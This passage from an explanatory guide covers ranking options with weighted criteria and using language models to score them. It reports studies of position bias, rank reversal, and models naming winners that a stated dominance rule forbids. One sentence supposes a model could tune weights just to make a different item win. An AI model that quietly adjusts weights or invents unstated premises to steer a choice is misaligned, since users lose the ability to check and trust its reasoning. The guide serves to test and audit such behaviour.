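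Their explanation is closely related to the range problem. A criterion's real influence is its weight times the gap between the grader's scores for replies that meet the criterion and replies that don't. If a grader gives 0.9 and 0.1 on one criterion but 0.6 and 0.4 on another, and the weights are equal, the first criterion counts four times as much.

Stretching every criterion to the same gap, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B, the share of groups ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a narrow gap also magnifies the errors in that criterion's scores.

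The test was unfair to the official weights, however, because Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking by counting how many criteria each reply met, which treats every criterion as equally important. Weights that reflect real differences in importance will sometimes produce a different ranking, and here each difference lowered their score. Weights trained on labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings, but the training target was the same count. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the official weights reflect what people value.

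## Combining scores and weights into a ranking

Ranking A, B and C with the additive model takes nine multiplications, six additions and a sort, which is routine once the company has settled its scores and weights. But if the weights are uncertain or missing, more than one service could come first, and a language model may still name a single winner.

### Why code should compute the totals

In a spreadsheet with the scores in columns B to D and the weights in row 6, `=SUMPRODUCT(B2:D2, B$6:D$6)` calculates the weighted total for the service in row 2. Copying the formula down the column applies the same weights to every service.

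The main reason to use code is that the company can check a formula once and rerun it under thousands of different weights, whereas a model may change methods without warning, as ChatGPT-o3 did in the electric car test. Arithmetic errors are a lesser reason, because current models probably get sums this small right nearly every time.

An older example shows that wrong figures can look plausible. Pereira, Basilio and Santos (2024), in *Enhancing Decision Analysis with a Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4 a table of seven materials ranked by many methods and asked whether the methods agreed. GPT-4 replied with an average rank for each material, to two decimal places. The ranks 1 to 7 add up to 28, so the seven averages should too, but GPT-4's add up to 28.49. It also reported that the sixth material usually came last, when the seventh did.

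A model can still write the code, and the company can check it against a total worked out by hand, such as A's 0.555. A model can also turn a description of priorities into weights. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a model proposes weights based on the user's description, and code computes the totals and picks the best item. The model is then given the weights and the winning item, revises the weights, and the cycle repeats. A model could adjust the weights just to make a different item win, so the user should see and approve the final weights.

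One experiment supports letting the grading model combine the criteria itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical and science questions while GPT-4o-mini graded its answers against checklists. In one version, GPT-4o-mini judged each item separately and code added up the results, weighting essential items at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole checklist and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Training on the single ratings worked better overall.

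The researchers set those weights by hand, so the result may only mean that the weights were poor. The versions also differed in how finely they graded, since each checklist item was pass or fail. A company with its own weights wants a ranking that follows them, and it can't tell from a single rating whether the ranking does.

Code will also apply a bad rule exactly as written, so the company has to include any veto in the rule. Otherwise, passing easy items can make up for failing a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns about weighted checklists. Beyond that, refining the formula may not be worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how the judgements on each criterion were weighted and grouped, not the judgements themselves, and found no consistent improvement.

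### Different methods on the same table

TOPSIS, the method that Bina and colleagues used for their climate policies, ranks options by distance. It puts the criteria on a common scale, multiplies by the weights, and constructs two imaginary options, one with the best figure on every criterion and one with the worst. Each real option then gets a closeness score:

closeness = d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻)

Here d⁺ is the option's distance from the imaginary best option and d⁻ is its distance from the imaginary worst, so a higher score is better. The table shows the TOPSIS results for A, B and C with the usual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

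| Method | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.555 | 0.589 | 0.634 | C, B, A |
| TOPSIS on the 0-to-1 scores | 0.523 | 0.465 | 0.542 | C, A, B |
| TOPSIS on the original figures | 0.131 | 0.869 | 0.596 | B, C, A |

The last row uses the standard version of TOPSIS, which divides each figure by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column. This turns accuracies of 85% to 92% into values from 0.555 to 0.601, and costs of $15 to $40 into values from 0.303 to 0.808. The spread in cost is 11 times the spread in accuracy, so cost decides the ranking even though its weight is 0.3. The company set its weights for scales of 80–95% and $50–$10, so the weights mean something different after the software rescales the data.

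Pereira and colleagues made a much larger comparison with pyDecision, their free library of 70 methods. The task was to choose a material for a tank that carries liquid nitrogen from seven metals, based on seven properties such as toughness and density. They ranked the metals with 31 methods and added two published rankings. All 33 rankings used the same table of data.

A stainless steel came first in 29 of the 33 rankings, and a titanium alloy in the other four. The methods disagreed more further down. One aluminium alloy came second under the CODAS method but sixth or seventh in most other rankings. The lowest Kendall's tau between two methods was 0.05, for CODAS and OCRA. They put 11 of the 21 pairs of materials in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, although both ranked the steel first.

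The most striking disagreement is VIKOR's ranking of the steel as sixth, which looks like a mistake. VIKOR combines each option's total weighted shortfall with its largest single one. With the published data and weights, the steel has the smallest shortfall of the seven options on both measures, so VIKOR's standard formula would rank it first. The cause may be a software setting. Someone still has to check that a ranking makes sense, even when code makes it repeatable.

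The company should choose a method whose assumptions it accepts before seeing the results. Otherwise a manager who prefers B can present the last row of the table above as an objective finding. Running many methods and taking the most common result isn't a good alternative, because some methods are near duplicates and would be counted more than once. Eleven of the 33 rankings are identical, including those from SAW and WSM, which are essentially two names for the additive model.

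### Whether models follow numerical weights

Putting weights in a prompt and letting the model choose works only if the model uses the weights. The direct test is to keep the table of scores fixed and vary the weights. For options A, B and C, a model that uses the weights should choose C under 0.5/0.3/0.2, A under 0.7/0.2/0.1 and B under 0.2/0.6/0.2. No published study appears to have run this test on current models.

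The most closely related experiments each have limitations. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with and without numerical weights for grading suppliers, and found that worked examples helped more when the prompt included the weights. But they tested only one set of weights, and only models from 2024 or earlier. The weights also seem to come from the formula behind the reference grades, which would mean that prompts with the weights contained part of the answer.

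*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) drew new weights for each simulated car sale, but the agents saw them only as verbal labels: "critical" for weights above 0.6, "important" for those above 0.3 and "flexible" for the rest. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also described shoppers' priorities in words, for example by saying they were on a tight budget.

Users can run the test by trying each of the three sets of weights in a separate conversation. A model that answers C every time isn't following the weights. Three right answers would be encouraging, but they wouldn't show that the model can handle a close decision, because the smallest winning margin is C's lead of 0.045 under the first set.

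### When the ranking is undetermined

Suppose the company knows only that accuracy should have the largest weight, then cost, then reliability. C's lead over A is:

V(C) − V(A) = −0.267 × accuracy weight + 0.375 × cost weight + 0.500 × reliability weight

A leads by 0.267 if accuracy has all the weight, while C leads by 0.203 if all three weights are equal. Both sets of weights fit the company's order (allowing ties), which is why the ranking formulas produced different winners.

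Pan and colleagues turn this into a general test. Let W be the set of all weights the user would accept, and let x be the list of score differences between two options, one for each criterion. The test finds the smallest and largest possible lead:

L = the minimum of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ over all weights in W

U = the maximum of the same sum over all weights in W

If L is above zero, the option whose lead x measures wins under every acceptable set of weights. If U is below zero, its rival does. In all other cases the comparison is undetermined. If the range runs from negative to positive, either option could win. If it only touches zero, a tie is possible, and if L and U are both zero, the options tie under all acceptable weights.

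When the company's conditions are simple limits on the weights or comparisons between them, the smallest and largest leads always occur at a corner of the permitted set, so code only has to check the corners. Ordering three criteria by weight gives a set with three corners, shown in the first three rows below. If the company also limits accuracy's weight to 0.55, the last two rows replace the first.

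| Weights (accuracy / cost / reliability) | C's lead over A | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | −0.267 | +0.200 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | +0.054 | −0.025 |
| 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | +0.203 | +0.017 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 / 0 | +0.022 | −0.003 |
| 0.55 / 0.225 / 0.225 | +0.050 | +0.076 |

With the limit, C's lead over A ranges from +0.022 to +0.203, so C beats A under any weights the limit allows. C's lead over B ranges from −0.025 to +0.076, so either could rank higher, depending on the weights. The company can drop A and decide whether C is worth $10 more than B.

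The test has to use the difference between two totals calculated with the same weights. Checking whether the services' separate ranges overlap can mislead, because each range may include totals from different weights. Under the same limits, A's total ranges from 0.483 to 0.586 and C's from 0.575 to 0.686. These ranges overlap even though A never beats C. A's total is highest when accuracy has a weight of 0.55 and the rest is split evenly, and C's total with those weights is 0.636.

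To choose between B and C, the company needs to specify its preferences further. If it gives cost a weight below 0.4, C wins. At exactly 0.4/0.4/0.2, B and C tie at 0.643.

The company could also consider how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. Choosing C when B is better would lose at most 0.025, while choosing B when C is better could lose 0.076. A cautious company might therefore choose C without narrowing the weights further. That rule is reasonable, but the company should record it as a new premise.

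Choosing cautiously when weights are uncertain often changes the decision. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5 models to supply weights for scheduling a clinic's appointments and running a minor injuries unit. It compared the choice under average weights with the choice that does best in the worst case across all plausible weights. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and 5 of 6 for the injuries unit. Averaging the weights can therefore hide uncertainty that affects the decision, though these comparisons don't show which choice was better for patients.

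### Sensitivity analysis

A company that already has exact weights can ask how far they would have to move before the winner changed. The simplest method varies one weight and keeps the others in proportion. If accuracy has weight w and the company splits the rest 3 to 2 between cost and reliability, the totals are:

A = 0.310 + 0.490w

B = 0.845 − 0.512w

C = 0.735 − 0.202w

B and C tie at w = 0.355, and C and A tie at w = 0.614, so B ranks first below 0.355, C between the two values, and A above 0.614. The next table shows the same analysis for each weight.

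| Weight varied | Current value | Range in which C wins | Winner below | Winner above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.355–0.614 | B | A |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.113–0.407 | A | B |
| Reliability | 0.2 | 0.050–1 | A | – |

The company doesn't need to worry much about the weight on reliability, because C wins unless that weight is almost zero. The weights on accuracy and cost deserve another look. C wins as long as a point of accuracy is worth between about $2.44 and $7.08. The current weights imply $4.44, but someone who would pay $8 should choose A.

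Changing one weight at a time can miss combinations of smaller changes. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index that ranks languages by the digital resources available for them, instead multiplied every weight by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the company does this with its three weights and rescales them to sum to 1, C wins about 79% of the time, B 12% and A 9%. C therefore stays ahead under most moderate changes, but these percentages aren't the probabilities that each service is best, because the company chose how much to vary the weights.

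Two rankings can correlate highly overall but still differ in how they order the options that matter most to the decision. In *ABAQUS*, the ranking with equal weights had a rank correlation of 0.959 with the original, but within one band of scores the correlation was only 0.220, so most of the original order there was lost. Similarly, *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) ranks language models by how far they change their register when prompted. The same four models came out on top under every composite scoring rule tested, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

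Some rankings change little when the weights change. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests AI agents on investment banking tasks and weights each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 by importance. Changing the scale to 1, 2, 4 and 6 or to 1, 9, 25 and 100, or tripling the weight of one category, never moved a model by more than one place, though a move of one place matters if it changes which model ranks first.

### Winners that the rule doesn't allow

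A language model can name a winner even without weights, whereas a spreadsheet would return an error or a meaningless total. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, published in November 2026, to measure how often this happens. It contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to 700 simple problems, such as sums and unit conversions. Each answer passes or fails on each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. One answer dominates the other in 2,566 pairs, the two are equal in 289, and each is better on at least one criterion in the remaining 1,345.

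In the main experiment, the models received only a list of which answer was better on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't misjudge the text. The instructions told them to name a winner only if it dominated, and to reply that the comparison was undetermined if each answer was better on at least one criterion. The instructions also prohibited adding weights or priorities and using majority voting.

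Six open models ran without reasoning, either because it was switched off or because they had no reasoning mode. All six got every dominance and equality case right, so they could handle the format and apply the easy parts of the rule, but they all broke the rule on the conflict cases.

| Model | Conflicts in which it named a winner | Same winner after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81.1%) | 176 |
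| Qwen3-8B | 345 (25.7%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22.4%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (17.6%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10.4%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (8.8%) | 0 |

Swapping the two answers separated real preferences from a habit of picking whichever came first. GLM picked the first-listed answer in both orders for 766 pairs, so its choice changed with the order. In 577 cases across the models, a model chose the same answer in both orders. That answer was always better on more criteria, and none of these cases involved a tie in the number of criteria. The models behaved as if they were counting criteria, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden, although their outputs don't show how they actually chose.

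Counting the criteria each service wins would always put C first among the three. C beats A on cost and reliability, and it beats B on accuracy and reliability. A company with weights of 0.2/0.6/0.2 would still get C instead of B, because counting ignores both the size of each difference and how much it matters. The result also depends on how the company divides up the criteria. If it split accuracy into separate criteria for short and long documents, and A led on both, A and C would tie at two criteria each.

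Reasoning nearly eliminated the naming of unsupported winners. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, EXAONE-4.0-32B and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on every possible combination of five results. With reasoning off, the three models named unsupported winners in 2,075 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts, or 21%. With reasoning on, they did so in 2, and they answered all 3,402 dominance and equality cases correctly, so they weren't just refusing to choose.

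Layout made a large difference when reasoning was off. The table shows how often each model named an unsupported winner when given the same information in each of three formats.

| Model, reasoning off | List of words | List of −1, 0 and +1 | Table with a row per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 26.9% | 37.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0% |

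Anyone using a fast model without reasoning should therefore put each criterion on its own row. Using code instead of the model to apply the dominance rule is more reliable and takes only four lines. When Pan and colleagues ran such code on Qwen3-8B's criterion scores for real chatbot replies, it corrected seven unsupported verdicts and left the other valid verdicts unchanged.

### A strong model without a trade-off rule

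Most people who ask for a ranking neither supply weights nor forbid the model from inventing them. Pan and colleagues tested this situation with GPT-6.1-sol, a strong reasoning model from OpenAI. They gave it the full text of 200 conflicting pairs from TradeoffBench, presenting each pair in both orders.

With the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in none of the 400 cases. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, also with reasoning on, named one in 84 and 31 cases, respectively. When the prompt asked only for an overall assessment, without mentioning trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 cases (44%), even though its own comparison of the criteria showed a conflict every time.

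In 119 of the 176 cases, the model didn't state the premise that made one answer better overall. Of these 119 replies, 52 contained only the comparisons and a verdict, and most of the others described the criteria without saying why one outweighed another. The model gave a premise in another 52 cases, usually that the winner was better on more criteria. The remaining five cases were ambiguous.

GPT-6.1-sol also tended to choose the answer that was better on more criteria. It did so in 166 of the 228 cases where there was such an answer, and named no winner in the other 62. When each answer was better on the same number of criteria, it named a winner in only 10 of 172 cases.

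Equal weights are a defensible assumption when a user gives none, because the user may well expect something close to them and would often find a refusal annoying. With pass-or-fail criteria, equal weighting amounts to counting how many criteria each option meets. These reasons support stating the assumption, which takes one sentence and lets the user object. They are weaker for services, where options can differ slightly or enormously on a single criterion.

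GPT-6.1-sol stated its premises more often when the material was less artificial. It judged 73 pairs of real chatbot replies from MultiPref, a collection of human ratings, again without a trade-off rule. It found a conflict in 37 judgements and named a winner in 36 of them, stating its premise in 29. The TradeoffBench figure of 119 out of 176 may therefore overstate how often the model leaves its premise unstated in everyday use, and the 44% figure may understate how often it picks a winner.

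A prompt can make room for the honest answer. When Yang and colleagues asked a model which of two checklist items mattered more, they told it to answer "neutral" unless the user's request gave a reason to prefer one. A similar prompt for the three services could be:

> Compare these services on accuracy, cost and reliability. I haven't decided how much each one matters. If one service is at least as good as the others on all three and better on something, name it. Otherwise, don't choose a winner. Tell me what I would have to value most for each service to come first. [table]

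### A correct rule with someone else's scores

A model can apply the rule perfectly and still give the wrong answer for the person concerned, because its scores may not reflect that person's judgement. In 23 of the MultiPref pairs, all four human raters agreed that each reply was better in some respect. Four reasoning models scored the same pairs on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness under the explicit dominance rule. GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, Qwen3-8B in 25 of 46, Qwen3.8-27B in 35 of 46 and Qwen3.5-9B in 25 of 29. All of these judgements followed the rule, because the model's own scores showed one reply dominating the other where the raters had seen a conflict.

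Pan and colleagues then tested how much the source of the scores matters, this time without any models. Each MultiPref rater had compared replies on the three criteria and chosen the better one overall. The researchers first applied the dominance rule to a rater's own criterion scores and checked the result against that rater's overall choice. Then they applied the same rule to the average of the other three raters' scores.

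The rule could decide 2,707 comparisons with either the rater's own scores or the averages. Its result contradicted the rater's overall choice in 16 of them (0.6%) when it used the rater's own scores and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the averages. Averaging wasn't the cause, because using one other person's scores in 2,175 of the same comparisons also raised disagreement, from 0.6% to 29.9%.

The 0.6% is probably too low. People who already prefer a reply may mark it up on every criterion (the halo effect), so their scores would match their choice almost automatically. But a disagreement rate of nearly 30% is still a serious reason to be cautious about borrowed scores. Borrowing matters little for cost, since $25 is the same for everyone. For a criterion such as readability or ease of integration, the people who will use the service should score it themselves or at least check the model's scores.

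Raters can also agree on the scores and still choose different replies. In 7 of the 23 conflicting pairs, raters who agreed on which reply was better on each criterion made opposite overall choices. In four of those pairs, some of these raters had given identical scores. They presumably weighed the criteria differently, which better scoring could not resolve.

The last audit measured the effect of declaring a trade-off rule to settle more cases. It used HUMAINE, a collection of human comparisons between chatbots on four criteria: task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety. Dominance alone decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required every criterion to have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, and named a winner only if it won under all such weights. In effect, a chatbot that was better on three criteria beat one that was better only on the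 fourth.

The rule decided another 756 comparisons, raising the share decided to 80.5%. These comparisons required a trade-off, and the rule contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of them, compared with 0.9% for dominance. The gain was small because one chatbot usually dominated the other. Dominance is less likely among competing services where better quality costs more.

The limits on the weights can also protect a particular concern. When the researchers raised the upper limit on the weight of trust and safety to 0.55, the other three criteria could no longer outweigh it under the rule. The rule then left 238 of the added comparisons undecided and made 14 fewer errors.

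Limits based on a person's own choices did worse. Pan and colleagues worked out acceptable weights for each of 80 MultiPref raters from up to four of their earlier choices between conflicting replies. This settled 110 more comparisons than dominance did. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the result contradicted it in 16 (15%). Four choices may be too few to determine someone's weights, and an additive model may not describe how that person decides. Before acting on a winner found this way, the company should show the people concerned the trade-off it implies, such as paying $10 more for C than for B to gain 3 points of accuracy and half a point of reliability.

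## Testing whether the ranking is stable

C comes first in the company's ranking. If a model supplied any part of that ranking, the order might change when someone repeats the request or lists the services differently. Neither affects the facts or the company's priorities, so if another service came first, something else would be influencing the result.

If a spreadsheet calculates the totals from the model's scores, only the scores can vary, so the company should repeat the scoring and check whether C still comes first. If the model returns the ranking itself, the company has to test the whole ranking.

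### Six tests

The company should change one thing at a time and run each version about ten times, always in a new conversation.

| Test | What to change | What to record | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | Share of runs with a different winner; average Kendall's tau between runs | The ranking is partly random, often because two options are close |
| Option order | List the services as C, B, A | Share of changed winners; each winner's place in the list | The model favours certain positions |
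| Criterion order | Put reliability first and accuracy last | Share of changed winners; tau with the original ranking | The layout affects how much each criterion counts |
| Wording | Rephrase the request, then the descriptions, keeping every fact | Share of changed winners; tau with the original ranking | The choice depends on phrasing, or the new phrasing implies another priority |
| Dominated option | Add a service that is worse than the others | Whether A, B and C keep their order | The scores depend on which options are present |
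| Pairwise choices | Ask about each pair separately, in both orders | Share of cyclic triples | No single ranking fits all the choices |

For three services, this takes about 120 short requests. Repetition comes first because it provides the baseline. If C loses 2 of 10 identical runs, losing 3 of 10 after a change of order is little evidence that order matters. Ten runs can detect only large problems. Even if C wins all ten, its true loss rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Thirty wins out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%.

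Kendall's tau compares two rankings of n options:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose the original ranking is C, B, A and a new run gives B, C, A. Two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The ranking C, A, B also has a tau of 0.33 with the original, although C still wins. A company that will buy only one service should therefore pay more attention to the share of runs that change the winner, while tau is more useful for a shortlist.

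Reversing the list is a quick check, but it leaves B in the middle, so a model that always picked the middle option would return B both times and look stable. With three services, the company can try all six orders. For a longer list, it can rotate the options until each has been in every position once, then also test each of those lists in reverse so that every option comes before every other equally often.

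If the winner keeps switching between B and C, the company can treat the two as nearly tied and review its weights. Choosing whichever wins more runs would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Rank reversal in the arithmetic

The dominated-option test can fail even when the model is not at fault, because some scoring methods produce rank reversal by themselves. Rank reversal is a change in the order of two options caused by adding or removing a third.

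Suppose the company keeps its usual weights and uses local scaling, so each scale runs from the worst to the best service present. It then adds service D, which offers 60% accuracy and 97.0% reliability for $45. All three other services dominate D.

| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.594 | – | C |
| With D | 0.550 | 0.851 | 0.838 | 0 | B |

Adding D moves B from last place to first, even though nobody would buy D. D stretches the accuracy scale from 7 points to 32, while accuracy's weight stays at 0.5. C's 3-point accuracy lead over B is therefore worth 0.047 instead of 0.214, too little to offset B's lower price.

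Fixed scales prevent this. With the company's original ranges, the totals for A, B and C stay the same whatever the company adds to the list. D's accuracy is below the bottom of the accuracy scale, so the company can give D a negative score for accuracy or exclude it without affecting the others.

Adjusting the weights to match the new scales, to about 0.80/0.13/0.07, also puts C back ahead of B, by 0.857 to 0.810. TOPSIS can have the same problem because its imaginary best and worst options depend on which options are included.

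A model told only to "normalize the figures" may well set the scales from the options it is given. Before concluding that the model is unstable, the company should check whether the scales changed. Putting the ranges in the prompt rules out changing scales as the cause.

### Position bias in shopping experiments

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which models shop for products and have to trade off price, rating and other attributes.

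In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". Each of three models made nearly 4,000 choices for a shopper who had stated no priorities.

All three models favoured the top row but differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

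The researchers then tried two instructions. One told the models not to be influenced by position, and the other added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows how much being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen, with 1 meaning no effect.

| Model | No instruction | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
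| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove its effect, and the change wasn't statistically significant for Claude or GPT-4.1. When price sensitivity was mentioned, a 10% discount raised a product's odds by between 81% and 165%, compared with about 20% before. Position still mattered, although Gemini now slightly favoured the bottom row.

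However, the remaining bias could offset a much smaller price difference. Without instructions, the top row could offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1. With the price instruction, the same estimates imply that it could offset a price increase of only about 11% for Claude and 7% for GPT-4.1. Stating a real priority therefore helped more than forbidding the bias.

The layout matters too. When Allouah and colleagues gave the models a plain text list and the price instruction, GPT-4.1 no longer significantly favoured the first product. None of Gemini's position effects was significant either, though Gemini made only about 800 choices in this version. Claude still gave the first product about three times the odds of the last.

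*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* had 17 models choose between two products on separate web pages, in more than 80,000 trials. When the products differed in both rating and price, viewing order had a significant effect on only four models. When the researchers made the ratings and prices equal, it affected 13, and 12 of those favoured the product they saw second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias against the first product grew from 2 percentage points to 47. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, favoured the first product by 17 points when the products differed, but viewing order had no significant effect on it when they were equal.

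Thirty people who faced the same choices showed a 4-point order effect, which wasn't statistically significant. This can't be compared fairly with Gemini's 47 points because the people saw only the products with different ratings and prices.

### The price of being listed first

Percentages like these are hard to interpret, because a bias that decides every tie may be too weak to affect any other choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) instead measured the strength of influences on a model's choice as an amount of money. They showed a model two matched products, raised the price of one in steps, and recorded the increase at which the model chose it only half the time. They call this increase the price equivalent.

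GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, which sounds like a mild bias. But when the two products were identical and cost the same, being first nearly always decided the choice for every model. The models differed in how easily price could overcome it:

| Model | Price increase that cancels the advantage of being first |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Jev | about 1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.2% |
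| Claude Haiku | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | at least 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 80% |

For most of these models, list position affects the choice only when the options are nearly tied. Under the company's first set of weights, C's lead over B is worth $6, or 24% of C's price. A model that followed those weights with a position bias worth 3% of the price would still choose C wherever it appeared in the list, but one with a bias worth 80% would often choose whichever service came first.

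Images may make the problem worse. When Buecheler and colleagues showed the model the two products in a screenshot, it chose the first one every time when the prices were equal and in 78% of trials when they differed by 30%. A company that has the figures as text should paste them instead of using a screenshot.

No fixed correction works in every case. The audit found a preference for the first option, most models in the 17-model study preferred the second, and in the mock store the best column depended on the model. Updates can also change the bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the top row went from a slight disadvantage to a clear advantage, and the most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper also changed. The company should record the model's version and repeat the tests after an update.

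Apart from Jev, the models in these shopping studies are well behind the current ones, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

### Adding an option that should not matter

Of the tests that added options, the one most like a multi-criteria choice used investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios by replying with a single letter, without reasoning first. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk than the other, every model was more likely to choose the better one.

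The researchers then added a third portfolio that was worse than both original portfolios. This should have left the odds between the original two unchanged, but often didn't. The researchers' index equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple or fall to a third. It averaged 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemma 4.

These figures exaggerate the practical problem, because a change of winner matters much more to the company than a change in confidence. If the odds in favour of a portfolio fall tenfold, from 1,000:1 to 100:1, the model still chooses it almost every time. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the strength of the preferences changes but their order mostly stays the same, so the risk of a different winner is greatest when two options are close.

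A model can also fail to choose a dominant option when its advantage is small. In one of the mock-store tests, eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better listing 28.7% of the time.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger study, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, but tested only label selection, such as deciding which of 77 banking requests a customer's message contains. This task involves no trade-off between criteria. They made 299,463 calls to Jev, which returns a probability for each label instead of writing text. Adding one label typically changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, even when Jev gave the new label almost no probability.

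On the banking messages, the top choice changed in 5–6% of cases after the researchers added an unrelated, random or similar label, and in 15% after they added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong label. When the original choice was close, the figures were 14–16% and 31%. Some of these changes are probably random, since identical calls to Jev also gave slightly different results.

Most of the paraphrase's probability came from the label it copied. If the same happens with services, listing B twice, once with monthly and once with annual billing, could distort the ranking more than adding an obviously bad option like D. The company can test this by adding a near-duplicate of the runner-up.

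Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label. The other labels then had almost no influence, but Jev picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Scoring each service in its own call should likewise keep D from affecting the scores of A, B and C. But the model then can't compare the services directly, which may make small differences harder to judge.

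### Cycles and agreement between runs

Three choices that contradict each other, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, form a cyclic triple. With three services there is only one triple to check. For a longer list, a program can count the cycles from the number of options that each option beats:

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

Here T is the number of cyclic triples, n is the number of options and sᵢ is the number of options that option i beats. The first term is the total number of triples, so dividing T by it gives the share that are cyclic.

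Suppose five options beat 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 others. There are 10 triples and the sum is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9, so one triple (10%) is cyclic. The cycle involves only the three middle options, so the winner isn't in doubt. A cycle that includes the leading options is more serious.

As a baseline, tossing a coin for every pair would make 25% of triples cyclic on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for each triple form a cycle. Unlike AHP's consistency ratio, the share of cyclic triples depends only on the direction of each judgement, not its size.

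The model with the lowest share of cycles may not have the highest agreement between runs. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare pairs of households in need of housing and pairs of emergency patients. Each record contained several pieces of information, so the task resembles a multi-criteria choice, although it ranks people by need rather than options by a buyer's preferences.

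Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest tau between runs on all four, but the most cycles on three of them. In theory, a program could do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. A program that picked a new random order for each run would produce no cycles and no agreement between runs, while one that always repeated the same contradictory choices would produce cycles and perfect agreement.

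A low tau in this study may be due to the sampling of pairs rather than a change in the model's judgements. To save money, the researchers asked about only 40% of the pairs and drew a new sample for each run. In a simulation where the judgements never changed, tau was about 0.55 when each run used 20% of the pairs and rose to 1 when each run used all of them. If a company finds few cycles but a low tau, it may need more comparisons. With ten options, it can avoid the problem by asking about all 45 pairs.

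Cycles seem to be less common when the options have only two attributes. In the portfolio study, Buchanan and Foster corrected for position and found that eleven of the twelve models were consistent in at least 95.7% of the triples scored. The twelfth, Claude Haiku 4.5, was consistent in 85.7%.

This test can miss position bias. Suppose a model always picks the first option and the program always lists pairs in alphabetical order. A then beats B and C, and B beats C, so there are no cycles and every run agrees. If the program listed each pair in random order, the same model's answers would look random. The company should ask about each pair in both orders, as Pan and colleagues did with TradeoffBench. It should also count the pairs with conflicting answers separately, because the formula assumes that every pair has a winner.

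### Wording and scoring errors

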